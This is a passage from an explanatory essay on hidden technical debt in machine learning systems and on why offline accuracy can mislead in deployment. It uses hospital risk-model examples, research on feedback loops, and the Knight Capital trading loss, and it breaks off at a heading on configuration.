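# Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems, and why accuracy metrics mislead in high-stakes deployment

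## The two claims and the terms they use

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that such software is fairly quick to build and put into service, but difficult and more expensive to maintain for years. They described this gap as a kind of debt. A second claim, often made alongside theirs but argued in other papers, is that a good score on stored test data does not establish that a system will behave reliably once people depend on it. This matters most in high-stakes deployment, such as in medicine, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone.

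### Cunningham's debt

The metaphor of technical debt comes from ordinary programming. In the early 1990s Ward Cunningham was helping to develop WyCash, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities, and the team kept rewriting parts of it that already worked. In a brief conference report, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) defended this habit by comparing new code to debt: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds a project up if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, the time programmers lose to code that is not quite right counts as interest. Cunningham warned that the debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a halt.

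Technical debt is the future maintenance work that a team takes on by choosing a quicker solution now. The principal is the work of fixing the design, and the interest is the extra work everyone does until it is fixed. The terms "technical debt" and "principal" are now standard, although neither appears in the 1992 report. Suppose a team skips a redesign to meet a release date. Doing the redesign later would take 15 working days, and the unimproved code adds two days of work a month. If the company plans to retire the program in six months, the interest comes to 12 days, so the redesign isn't worth doing. If the program stays in use for five years, the interest comes to 120 days.

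Martin Fowler, a software designer, also allows in *Technical Debt Quadrant* that a team may sensibly leave a flaw alone if it is in code that people rarely touch. He distinguishes deliberate debt, which a team takes on knowingly, from inadvertent debt, which it takes on without noticing. Cunningham's idea was closer to the inadvertent kind. In a 2009 video (transcript on Amara), he said that many people had misread the metaphor as a licence to write poor code and tidy it up later. He meant code that faithfully reflects the programmers' partial understanding of the problem. As they learn more, the code matches their understanding less and less, and they keep running into the differences.

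Hidden debt is technical debt that sits in the interactions between parts of a system, where reading the code does not reveal it. The redesign calculation needs two numbers, and a team has neither for debt it has not noticed. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning is especially prone to hidden debt because data, as well as code, determine what the system does. They conceded that the debt metaphor provides no strict measure that a team could track over time. Working fast now does not show that a team has little debt, because the full effects appear only later.

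### Training, held-out data and the offline score

A hypothetical hospital wants early warning of patients who are about to get worse. Its archive covers thousands of past admissions, and for any moment in an admission, the developers can look up whether the patient died or went to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Each example pairs an input (the record up to that moment) with a known outcome, and learning from such pairs is called supervised learning. The developers choose a form of model with adjustable numbers, known as parameters. A training program then changes those numbers in small steps to bring the model's outputs closer to the outcomes in the archive.

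A model's performance on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, because its parameters have already adapted to the training examples. In the extreme case, a model could memorise them. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and use them only to estimate performance. These held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. Offline evaluation means scoring a model on stored data, before or apart from live use. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht call training on one part of the data and testing on another the train-test paradigm, and describe it as a variant of trial and error.

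What the offline score estimates has an exact definition, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give in a tutorial with mostly biomedical examples. Write X for a record, Y for the true outcome, f for the model and L for the loss, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity that the hospital cares about is the average loss over the cases the model will meet in use:

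R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], where the pair (X, Y) comes from the deployment population.

Nobody can compute this, because most of those cases lie in the future. Developers compute an average over N held-out cases instead:

R̂(f) = (1/N) × the sum of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) over the N cases.

If the model gives the wrong answer for 80 of 1,000 held-out patients, R̂ is 0.08 and accuracy is 92%. R̂ is a fair estimate of R only if those patients resemble the ones the model will serve, but the second formula gives the same R̂ whether or not they do. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. A hospital can cause it by opening a new ward, replacing its laboratory equipment or admitting patients during an epidemic.

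An offline score can also mislead when nothing in the hospital has changed. If the model makes a prediction every four hours, a patient who stays five days contributes 30 rows to the archive. A developer who splits the rows at random will put rows from the same patient in both the training and test sets, and the score will then partly measure how well the model recognises patients it has already seen. Baygin and colleagues insist that the data be split by whatever will be new in use, which here is the patient. They count 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people as 30 independent cases for any claim about new people. Averaging over many random splits makes the score more stable but doesn't correct this error.

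Reusing the test set undermines the evaluation more slowly. If developers check the held-out score, adjust the model and check again, each new version depends partly on the earlier scores. The held-out data are then no longer independent of the model, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that the statistical guarantee behind the holdout method no longer applies.

Once the developers are satisfied with the score, they connect the model to the live record system and choose a risk level above which staff receive an alert. The model's inputs are then whatever nurses, laboratories and other programs enter. The outcomes arrive later and are harder to interpret than those in the archive. If staff act on an alert and the patient recovers, the record does not show whether the alert was a false alarm or the reason for the recovery.

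### A model that reads a record in order

The hospital's model is a sequence model, which means its input is an ordered series, such as words, events or measurements over time. Order matters in a hospital record because a fall in blood pressure after a sedative suggests something different from the same fall before it. Every four hours, the model processes the patient's record since admission and outputs a new probability. A patient's probability might be 4% on arrival, 9% after a drop in blood pressure, 22% when a blood test shows rising lactate (often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), and 12% the next morning, after treatment.

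Researchers have built models like this. The system in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) converts hospital records into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and learns to predict the next token. It uses these predictions to estimate a patient's risk of clinical instability and of death in the year after a first diagnosis of heart failure. *EHR-R1* (2025) describes a language model for electronic health records that, among other things, uses the sequence of events so far to predict whether an emergency patient will move to intensive care within 12 hours or return to the emergency department within 72 hours.

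An interpretable model is designed so that a person can see how its inputs lead to its output. In a simple design, each entry in the record earns points, which shrink as the entry ages, and a fixed formula turns the total into a probability. A doctor could check the sum by hand and see that the lactate result accounted for most of the jump from 9% to 22%. A doctor could not do this with a large neural network, because the same jump would result from millions of multiplications, none of which has an obvious clinical meaning. Developers of such networks often add a separate explanation, such as a display that highlights parts of the record. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually drives the output, and a display like this may not be fully faithful.

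Some authors use the word "interpretable" more loosely. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* applies it to a scheme that sorts patients into four discharge pathways by their predicted risks. Four groups are easier to act on than a pair of probabilities, but a doctor cannot learn from them which entries in the record put a patient in one group rather than another.

### Two claims with different histories

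The first claim is that machine learning systems accumulate maintenance costs that ordinary code inspection does not reveal. The second is that accuracy in offline evaluation does not establish reliability in use. Either could be true without the other. A hospital might spend little on running its model for years while the model misses a kind of patient who was rare in the archived records. Another hospital might spend heavily on upkeep and get dependable warnings.

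The two problems can occur together. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units without telling the team that maintains the model. The live predictions go wrong, but the stored test data still contain the old units, so anyone who reruns the offline evaluation will get 92% again. The undeclared link between the laboratory's software and the model is hidden debt, and the unchanged score shows how offline accuracy can fail to reveal unreliable behaviour.

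Two Google papers make the claim about cost, but not the other claim, which people often credit to them as well. "Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt" (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2014) had eight authors and appeared at a workshop of the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in Montreal. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) is a longer version with ten authors, which the main conference accepted as a poster. Its abstract repeats the earlier list of risk factors, including entanglement, hidden feedback loops and changes in the external world, and adds configuration problems.

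The two papers offer very little on the claim about accuracy. In their section on monitoring, Sculley and colleagues discuss unit tests of single components and end-to-end tests of running software, and warn that "in the face of a changing world such tests are not sufficient" as evidence that a system works as intended. These tests are different from a model's score on held-out data, and the proposed remedy is live monitoring with an automated response. Sculley and colleagues also conclude that a tiny gain in accuracy rarely justifies a massive increase in complexity, but this advice assumes that the gain is real.

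Neither paper discusses interpretability or treats high-stakes use as a separate subject. The examples in the 2015 paper come mostly from a web company's business, such as advertisements, spam filters and product pages. Its closest example to a disaster is one sentence about the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The paper does not argue that accuracy misleads in medicine, so citing it for that claim is a mistake.

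Sculley took up that argument later, with other colleagues. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues, with Sculley as last author, presents a checklist of 28 tests and monitoring needs for systems in live use. One item is to show that a system's offline metrics correlate with the results the team cares about in service. The suggested method is a small live experiment that gives some users a deliberately worsened model to see whether the live results worsen too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and a large group of colleagues, again with Sculley last, made the full case that models with equally good held-out scores can behave very differently in use. The journal version appeared in 2022 and includes a case study on clinical risk prediction from health records.

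### What could support each claim

The 2014 and 2015 papers are based on engineers' experience. Sculley and his coauthors credit the "accumulated folk wisdom" of their colleagues, and they report no measurements of how often the problems arise or what they cost. Such accounts can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, and Google's systems may not be typical.

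Developers sometimes flag their own shortcuts in code comments, with words such as "TODO" or "HACK", and researchers can count this self-admitted technical debt by searching thousands of projects in code archives. Developers can flag only the debt they have noticed, so these counts miss much of the hidden kind. Interviews with practitioners can reveal some of what the comments leave out, but the samples are small and memories are fallible. Incident records describe real consequences, sometimes in great detail, but only for failures that somebody detected and chose to report.

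Researchers test the claim about accuracy with other methods. Theory can show that a model's held-out score may not match its behaviour in live use, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. In a controlled experiment, researchers can train many models that differ in one respect, confirm that their held-out scores match, and then compare them on a stress test, an evaluation that probes a single required behaviour. This can isolate a cause, but only in a setting that the researchers chose. Field studies observe a model in a working hospital or business. Their results come closest to what a buyer of such a system needs to know, but patients, staff and software all change during the study, so it is often hard to tell which change produced the result.

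## How a learned model ties the parts of a system together

Programmers keep large software manageable by dividing it into modules. Each module has a stated job, and a programmer can rewrite its code without affecting the others as long as it still does that job. Sculley and colleagues argued in their 2015 paper that learned models do not fit this scheme. Teams use machine learning when they cannot specify the behaviour they want without relying on outside data, so they have no full specification to check a change against. A change in one part of the system can then alter results in another without anything in the code to indicate that it will.

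### Changing anything changes everything

Entanglement is the property that changing one input or setting of a learned model changes the effect of the others. It arises because training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the total error. Suppose that a hospital patient's true risk of deterioration, in per cent, is 4 plus 6 for each abnormal vital sign, such as pulse or blood pressure. A model with only that input learns the 6. The developers then add a second input, the number of extra blood tests that doctors have ordered. In the archive, doctors ordered one extra test for each abnormal sign, so the two counts always agree, and any pair of weights that adds up to 6 fits equally well. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours an equal split: 3² + 3² is 18, while 6² + 0² is 36. The model becomes:

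risk (%) = 4 + 3 × abnormal signs + 3 × extra tests.

No prediction on the archive changes. The weight on the vital signs has halved, though, and nobody touched that input.

Changing one input to a model can change the weights it gives the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, data sampling and almost any other adjustment. Taken literally, the principle goes too far, since adding an input to a simple linear model leaves the weight of an uncorrelated input roughly unchanged. It is more useful as a working rule, because a team rarely knows in advance which changes are harmless and so should test the whole model after each one.

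One remedy in the paper is to train separate models for separate parts of the problem and combine their outputs in an ensemble. This suits problems that divide naturally, such as sorting items into categories that do not overlap. But many ensembles work well because their members make different mistakes, and relying on that creates a new entanglement. Suppose three models decide by majority vote, each gets 90 of 100 cases right, and no two are wrong on the same case. At least two are right on every case, so the ensemble scores 100%. A developer then replaces the third model with one that makes only five mistakes, all on cases that the first model also gets wrong. The new model is more accurate than the old one, but the ensemble falls to 95% because the first and third models now outvote the second on those five cases.

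The other remedy is to accept entanglement and look for its effects. Sculley and colleagues mention a visualisation tool that let researchers see how a change affected many subsets of the data, and they recommend computing metrics for each subset. This can still miss a change in a subset that nobody chose to measure.

### Corrections stacked on corrections

A team often has a model for one problem and needs an answer to a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. For example, if a hospital's general model overstates risk on the maternity ward by 6 percentage points, the second model learns to subtract 6. If the general model's developers later reduce the overstatement to 3 points, their model becomes more accurate, but the maternity ward's predictions go from correct to 3 points too low because the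 second model still subtracts 6.

Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. Another team might have built a further correction for twin pregnancies on top of the maternity one, and it would go wrong too. The chain can reach what they call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model extra inputs that distinguish the cases (here, the ward), so that it learns the corrections itself. The alternative is to build a separate model for the new problem, which needs its own data and upkeep. A single model avoids this duplicated work but entangles the two problems more closely.

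The maternity team could retrain its correction. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested whether retraining is enough in *Fixes That Fail*. They used a system that a self-driving car might have, with two cameras side by side. An upstream model estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right images, and the system uses that shift to calculate the point's distance. Downstream models then use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians. They trained two versions of the upstream model on a public set of driving images, one to minimise errors in distance and the other to minimise errors in the shift. The second version estimated the shift more accurately, with an average test error of 1.21 against 1.28 for the first.

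Wu and colleagues then retrained the car detectors for the better upstream model, and the detectors got worse. Average precision, a detection score where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one detector design and from 33.64 to 32.78 for another, probably because the upstream model had improved at close range but deteriorated further away, where most of the cars were. One of the pedestrian detectors fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64. But when they trained the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres, both designs scored higher with the better upstream model, and this detector rose from 30.53 to 34.20.

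Wu and colleagues also worked out where the damage can come from. They split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error rises when the new upstream output is less useful for the downstream task, as probably happened with the cars. Approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to exploit the better output, and estimation error rises when it has too few training examples to do so. With two upstream models, an improved model may also merely duplicate the other's predictions, so the downstream model loses information that only the old version supplied. This is the ensemble problem again, and here retraining cannot restore the missing information.

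The experiment confirms that a local improvement can harm the whole system even after retraining. It does not support the 2015 paper's stronger claim that improving any component of a cascade causes harm. The losses in car detection were about one point, and the first detector scored 68.06 when it received perfect upstream data, so large upstream improvements would still help. Wu and colleagues add that upstream improvements often help downstream models.

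The effect can be easier to see when no model is retrained. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) reprints an example from Nushi and colleagues (2017), in which one component lists the objects in a picture and a language model writes a caption from the list. The original list wrongly included a computer, and the caption placed a teddy bear on top of one. After the researchers corrected the list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the list contained no person. The language model often produced a plausible caption from an imperfect list, but a perfect list did not guarantee a better caption.

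### Unknown users and changing suppliers

Often the owners of a model do not know who uses its output. A bed-management program might read a hospital's risk scores from a log file and reserve an intensive care bed for any patient above 20%. If the model's developers rescale the scores so that patients who scored just above 20% now score 15%, they will adjust their own alert threshold, but the bed program will stop reserving beds for those patients. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an undeclared consumer, and warn that it can make even improvements to the model expensive or dangerous.

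"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends restricting access to the model's output or requiring a service-level agreement, a formal commitment about what one system will supply to another. The paper does not estimate the burden this would place on engineers, but it notes that engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient. A permission step makes every signal less convenient, including for people with a good reason to use it.

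A model also depends on the sources of its inputs. An input is unstable if its behaviour changes over time. It can change by itself, when it comes from another learned model that updates or from a table that is recomputed as new data arrive, or because a different team owns it and may change it at any time. Sculley and colleagues point out that correcting an input can do as much damage as introducing a fault, because the model may have learned to compensate for the original error.

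Suppose the hospital's analyser reports every lactate value 20% too high. Over the usual range, a patient's true risk, in per cent, is 2 + 6 × lactate. The model receives only the inflated readings, so it learns:

risk (%) = 2 + 5 × reported lactate.

This gives the right answer, because 5 × 1.2 = 6. A patient whose true lactate is 4 has a reported value of 4.8 and a predicted risk of 26%, just above the alert threshold of 25%. The supplier then corrects the analyser in a routine update without telling the model's developers. Tests of the analyser would show an improvement, but the same patient now has a reported value of 4.0 and a predicted risk of 22%, so staff get no alert, although the true risk is still 26%. The shortfall in percentage points equals the lactate value, so the predictions are furthest off for patients with the highest readings.

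To prevent this, Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed, versioned copy of the input until the team has checked the new one. The hospital could multiply the corrected readings by 1.2 before passing them to the model, and stop when it has retrained the model on true values. Somebody must then maintain two versions of the same signal, and the fixed copy may go out of date. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a table that assigns words to topics, where a frozen copy would lack any word that came into use later.

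Compilers and linkers, the tools that turn source code into a working program, can identify which pieces of code depend on which. Tools that did the same for data were much rarer in 2015. Sculley and colleagues describe one such tool, with which engineers annotated data sources and features (the inputs to a model) and automated checks confirmed that every dependency was annotated. This makes it safer to move or delete a data source, although the annotations take work. They also suggest that a team ask whether it can trace all its data dependencies, including the indirect ones.

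### Inputs that contribute almost nothing

Some inputs could go without any loss of accuracy, but while they remain, a fault in them can bring the system down. Sculley and colleagues list four ways in which these underused inputs get into a model:

- A legacy input was useful early on, and newer inputs have since made it redundant without anyone noticing.
- Bundled inputs arrive as a group. The group as a whole helps, and a team in a hurry adds every member without checking each one.
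- A tiny-gain input (an "ε-feature" in the paper) raises accuracy very slightly, and researchers keep it even if it adds a lot of complexity.
- Correlated inputs move together, although one has a more direct causal link to the outcome. Many training methods credit both equally, or even choose the one without the causal link.

In the paper's main example, a company is changing its product numbers. To ease the transition, the team gives the model both the old and the new number. New products have only a new number, but older ones may have both, and the model continues to rely on the old number for some of them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The paper says only that this "will not be a good day" for the people who maintain the system. Whoever deletes the code is tidying up a scheme the company has abandoned, and has no obvious reason to suspect that a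 model still depends on it.

A model with correlated inputs can fail even when every data source works perfectly. In the model that counts abnormal vital signs and extra blood tests, the two inputs have equal weight, which does no harm as long as the counts agree. But if the hospital starts ordering exactly two extra tests for every patient, the counts no longer agree for most patients. For a patient with four abnormal signs, the model now gives a risk of 4 + 12 + 6 = 22%, when the true risk is 28%. For a patient with none, it gives 4 + 0 + 6 = 10%, when the true risk is 4%. The model now underestimates risk for the sickest patients and overestimates it for the healthiest, though it is still right for patients with two abnormal signs.

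To find underused inputs, Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out each input in turn and measuring how much worse the model performs. For a model with 200 inputs, that can mean 200 extra training runs. Correlated inputs can also make the results misleading, because the model may perform just as well without either one but much worse without both.

### Models that shape their own training data

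A live system can also influence the data that developers later use to retrain it, which Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop. An online shop, for example, collects few clicks on products that its model ranks too low for customers to see. The theoretically correct solution is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes chooses an option that looks inferior in order to learn about it. These algorithms may not cope with the huge number of possible actions in a real system, so the paper also suggests adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. Randomness gives some users a worse result, which on a hospital ward could mean withholding warnings from some patients.

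Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how badly a direct loop can behave. They imagined a police officer who visits one of two areas each day and decides where to go by drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each area. The officer returns the ball and, on discovering a crime, adds another of the same colour. Crime in the unvisited area adds nothing. If n is the number of balls for an area and λ is its crime rate, the chance that the next added ball belongs to area A is:

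n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. If the urn starts evenly divided, the chance that the next ball added is A's is 10/21, or 47.6%. If A's share of the balls has fallen to 40%, the chance is 37.7%. The chance is always a little below A's current share, so that share tends to keep shrinking. In the long run the officer goes only to B, though patrols in proportion to crime would have given A 47.6% of the visits. When the two crime rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on the starting balls, so the patrols don't come to reflect the equal rates.

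Real police forces also receive reports from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. According to their formula, if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, A gets 46.4% of the visits, close to its fair share. If discoveries have 90% of the weight, A gets only 37.6%. They also showed that altering the incident data before it enters the system can prevent runaway feedback and recover the true rates without changing the prediction program.

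In a hospital, a model's predictions can create a feedback loop by changing the outcomes later used to update it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, staff may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient's death will appear to confirm the prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this with intensive care records, updating a mortality model every year. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm enters the data as a death. Alert thresholds are usually chosen by maximising a score that balances false alarms against missed cases, which here gave false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. Lowering this to 9% reduced initial accuracy only slightly and left a better model in most later years. Larger neural networks deteriorated more than simpler ones when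 the initial rate of false alarms was high. Hospitals often test a model first in a silent trial, where clinicians do not see its predictions, but Adam and colleagues note that such a trial cannot reveal this loop.

Correct predictions can spoil the data too. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record links a dangerous pattern with survival, and a model that trains on many such records will underestimate the danger. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this and other loops using data from 130,000 patients. They assumed that acting on a model's warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted, and then retrained the model on the altered records. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity,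 the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48. The starting values of 0.44 and 0.60 both come from simulations without any loop, so specificity also varied a good deal for other reasons.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) later estimated the effect for CHARTwatch, which has been predicting deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to judge how often an alert prevented harm. The setting that best matched CHARTwatch assumed a 10% chance that an alert would save the patient. Their retraining simulations put the loss of AUC at under 2% per round, far less than in Vaid's simulation,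 although the losses add up over time. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome appeared to help. These figures are estimates because the retraining was simulated, but they are based on what staff at one hospital actually did.

A hospital could avoid the loop by never retraining, but a fixed model gets worse as patients and practice change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared fixed and retrained models in a simulation on real records. The fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly.

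Sometimes an earlier model has already influenced all the data developers have to start with. While developers were building version 4 of SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, general practitioners could already see the scores from version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a practical problem, since doctors may have acted on those scores and changed the outcomes that version 4 had to learn.

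### Loops between separate systems

Sculley and colleagues call it a "hidden feedback loop" when two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. One program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either program changes what visitors click on, which changes the other's data. The two systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model, for example, could affect another firm's trades. Developers may not know that a hidden loop exists, whereas they can study a direct loop as a statistical problem within their own system. The paper offers no specific remedy for hidden loops.

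Vaid and colleagues simulated two versions of this problem in intensive care. In one, a hospital uses a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later trains another model to predict death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data. When the first model prevented 5% of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 18 of those deaths became survivals in the records, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When it prevented 50%, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 0.54. AUC barely changed, falling from 0.86 to 0.83 at most. An earlier paper by Adam's group, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), also found AUC misleading when there was a feedback loop, and recommended monitoring the false alarm rate.

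In the other version, both models run at once. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction may no longer apply. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), each model in the published study reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

A loop does not have to run away. If 70% of an error survives each turn, 17% of it is left after five turns. If each turn makes the error 10% larger, it has grown by 61%. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, give a more general treatment (they use "hidden" more broadly, to include a single model that affects its own data). They describe each round of training and use as a transformation D that turns the current distribution of data f into the next one:

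f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t).

One paper derives conditions under which the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes shrinks to nothing, and others under which it widens without limit. A shrinking gap may show only that the data have come to agree with the model, even though it looks like success. The paper's experiments matched the theory but used only two synthetic data sets.

The property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of a home's value, the Zestimate, which can influence the sale prices used to make later estimates. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, studied how prices anchored to such estimates feed back into the training data. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) simulated a city of about a million houses and found that price inflation rose in proportion to the size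 of the estimator's errors.

*Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) uses real sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow changed its algorithm three times in 2019, suddenly moving many estimates for reasons unrelated to the homes. These changes made it possible to separate the influence of the estimate from that of the home's real value. A 1% higher estimate raised the seller's asking price by 0.733% on average. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. Estimates therefore did feed back into prices, but each effect was less than one-for-one, and averaging across comparable homes diluted errors further. When the pandemic disturbed local prices in March 2020, the resulting differences between neighbourhoods faded within months. For this market, the field evidence is more convincing than the simulated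 inflation because it measures how buyers and sellers responded.

The risk also varies by field. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), feedback loops are common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less so in weather forecasting, where a forecast does not change the weather. Feedback can also be useful. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that engineers who study dynamical systems sometimes find that it gives a system desirable properties.

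### The 2015 paper as evidence

The 2015 paper rests on engineers' experience and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that a machine learning system costs more to maintain than an ordinary program of similar size. Readers have to take on trust the abstract's claim that "massive ongoing maintenance costs" are common. Most of the examples are hypothetical. The one about product numbers begins with "suppose", and the paper does not name a product or say whether the failure happened.

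It is much stronger as an account of mechanisms. Most of them follow from how training works, as the small calculations with lactate and blood tests show, and a reader can check the reasoning without trusting the engineers. The engineers' experience is a further reason to think the problems matter in practice. Later experiments have confirmed that improvements can make a system worse and that feedback loops can corrupt training data, though the damage varied widely in size and sometimes faded. The claim about undeclared consumers depends more on the engineers' word because it concerns how colleagues behave under pressure.

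*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) provides a little evidence from other companies. It draws on the experience of people who had worked on seven projects, at firms ranging from start-ups to multinationals. Two projects had clearly met unintended feedback loops: a property valuation system that several Swedish banks used, and a media recommendation service. Five had trouble with what Arpteg and colleagues call dependency management, but they mainly mean the effort of keeping up with new processors and frequently changing software, which is a different problem from a supplier correcting an input without notice. They chose the projects to illustrate a range of challenges, so two out of seven is not an estimate of how common feedback loops are.

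## Pipelines, configuration and monitoring around the model

The hospital's model depends on other programs to collect the records, turn them into inputs, train the model, send its scores to the wards and check the results. The second half of "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" covers this surrounding software. Many of the software's problems also occur in ordinary programs, and a team can find some of them by reading the code. Entanglement and feedback loops are harder to find that way.

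### Glue code, jungles and dead branches

Researchers often publish learning methods as general-purpose packages. A team that adopts one must write code to get data into the package and results out of it, which Sculley and colleagues call glue code. The hospital's developers might rearrange laboratory results into the package's table format, fill in missing values and translate the output into alerts. Switching to a better package would mean rewriting this code, so the team tends to stay with the old one. Sculley and colleagues recommend wrapping packages in a common interface for the rest of the system to use. They add that writing the learning method from scratch may take less work, because a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code.

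The 5% figure is an estimate from experience, and no published count supports it. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives a line count for Rasa, open-source software for building chat assistants. Of the labelled lines, 57.1% processed data, 33.5% defined or used models, and 9.4% defined or used hand-written rules. The researchers left out general utility code, so the models' share of the whole program is lower than 33.5%. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) examined 2,928 open-source systems in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* and found that they consisted mainly of traditional code. Both studies support the general point that most of the code in these systems is not machine learning code, but 5% may be far too low for some systems, especially if code that merely calls a model counts as machine learning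 code.

Data preparation can turn into what the paper calls a pipeline jungle. Suppose the hospital's laboratory results arrive in an hourly export and its ward transfers in a nightly file. One script joins them by patient number, a second removes the duplicates that the join creates, and a third takes a sample for training. Each script made sense when somebody added it, but the team now has to run the whole chain to test a change. Sculley and colleagues recommend planning data collection and preparation as a whole, even if that means scrapping the existing pipeline.

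*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* suggests that the root cause may be too sharp a division between researchers and engineers, and favours mixed teams. McAteer (2020), an engineer who had also worked at Google, disagrees in *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt*, a review of the paper's advice. In McAteer's experience, engineers burn out when they report to both a research director and an engineering director but have no authority to change anything. Both views rest only on experience.

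When a system is hard to rework, the easiest way to try a new method is to add it to the live program as a branch that runs only when a certain setting is on. Abandoned branches pile up as dead experimental codepaths. Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends reviewing the branches regularly and deleting unused ones.

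### What happened at Knight Capital

The paper's example of this danger is the trading firm Knight Capital's $465 million loss. The press release the paper cites, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), gives the loss only as "more than $460 million". The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the same figure and describes the cause in detail.

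Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. The router contained a function named Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Without that count, the function would not stop once it had filled an order.

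In July 2012 Knight installed a new function to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on/off flag for it. A technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, and Power Peg started running there too.

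The order supports the paper's account that obsolete code was at fault, although Power Peg was a discontinued business function and, as far as the order shows, not an experiment. Knight also had no rule requiring a second technician to check an installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings.

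This was a failure of conventional trading software. The order describes a router that followed programmed instructions and does not mention a learned model. The failure is good evidence that dead code can be ruinous. Machine learning systems contain dead code too, but this case does not show that they are more prone to such failures than other programs.

### Configuration as a source of error

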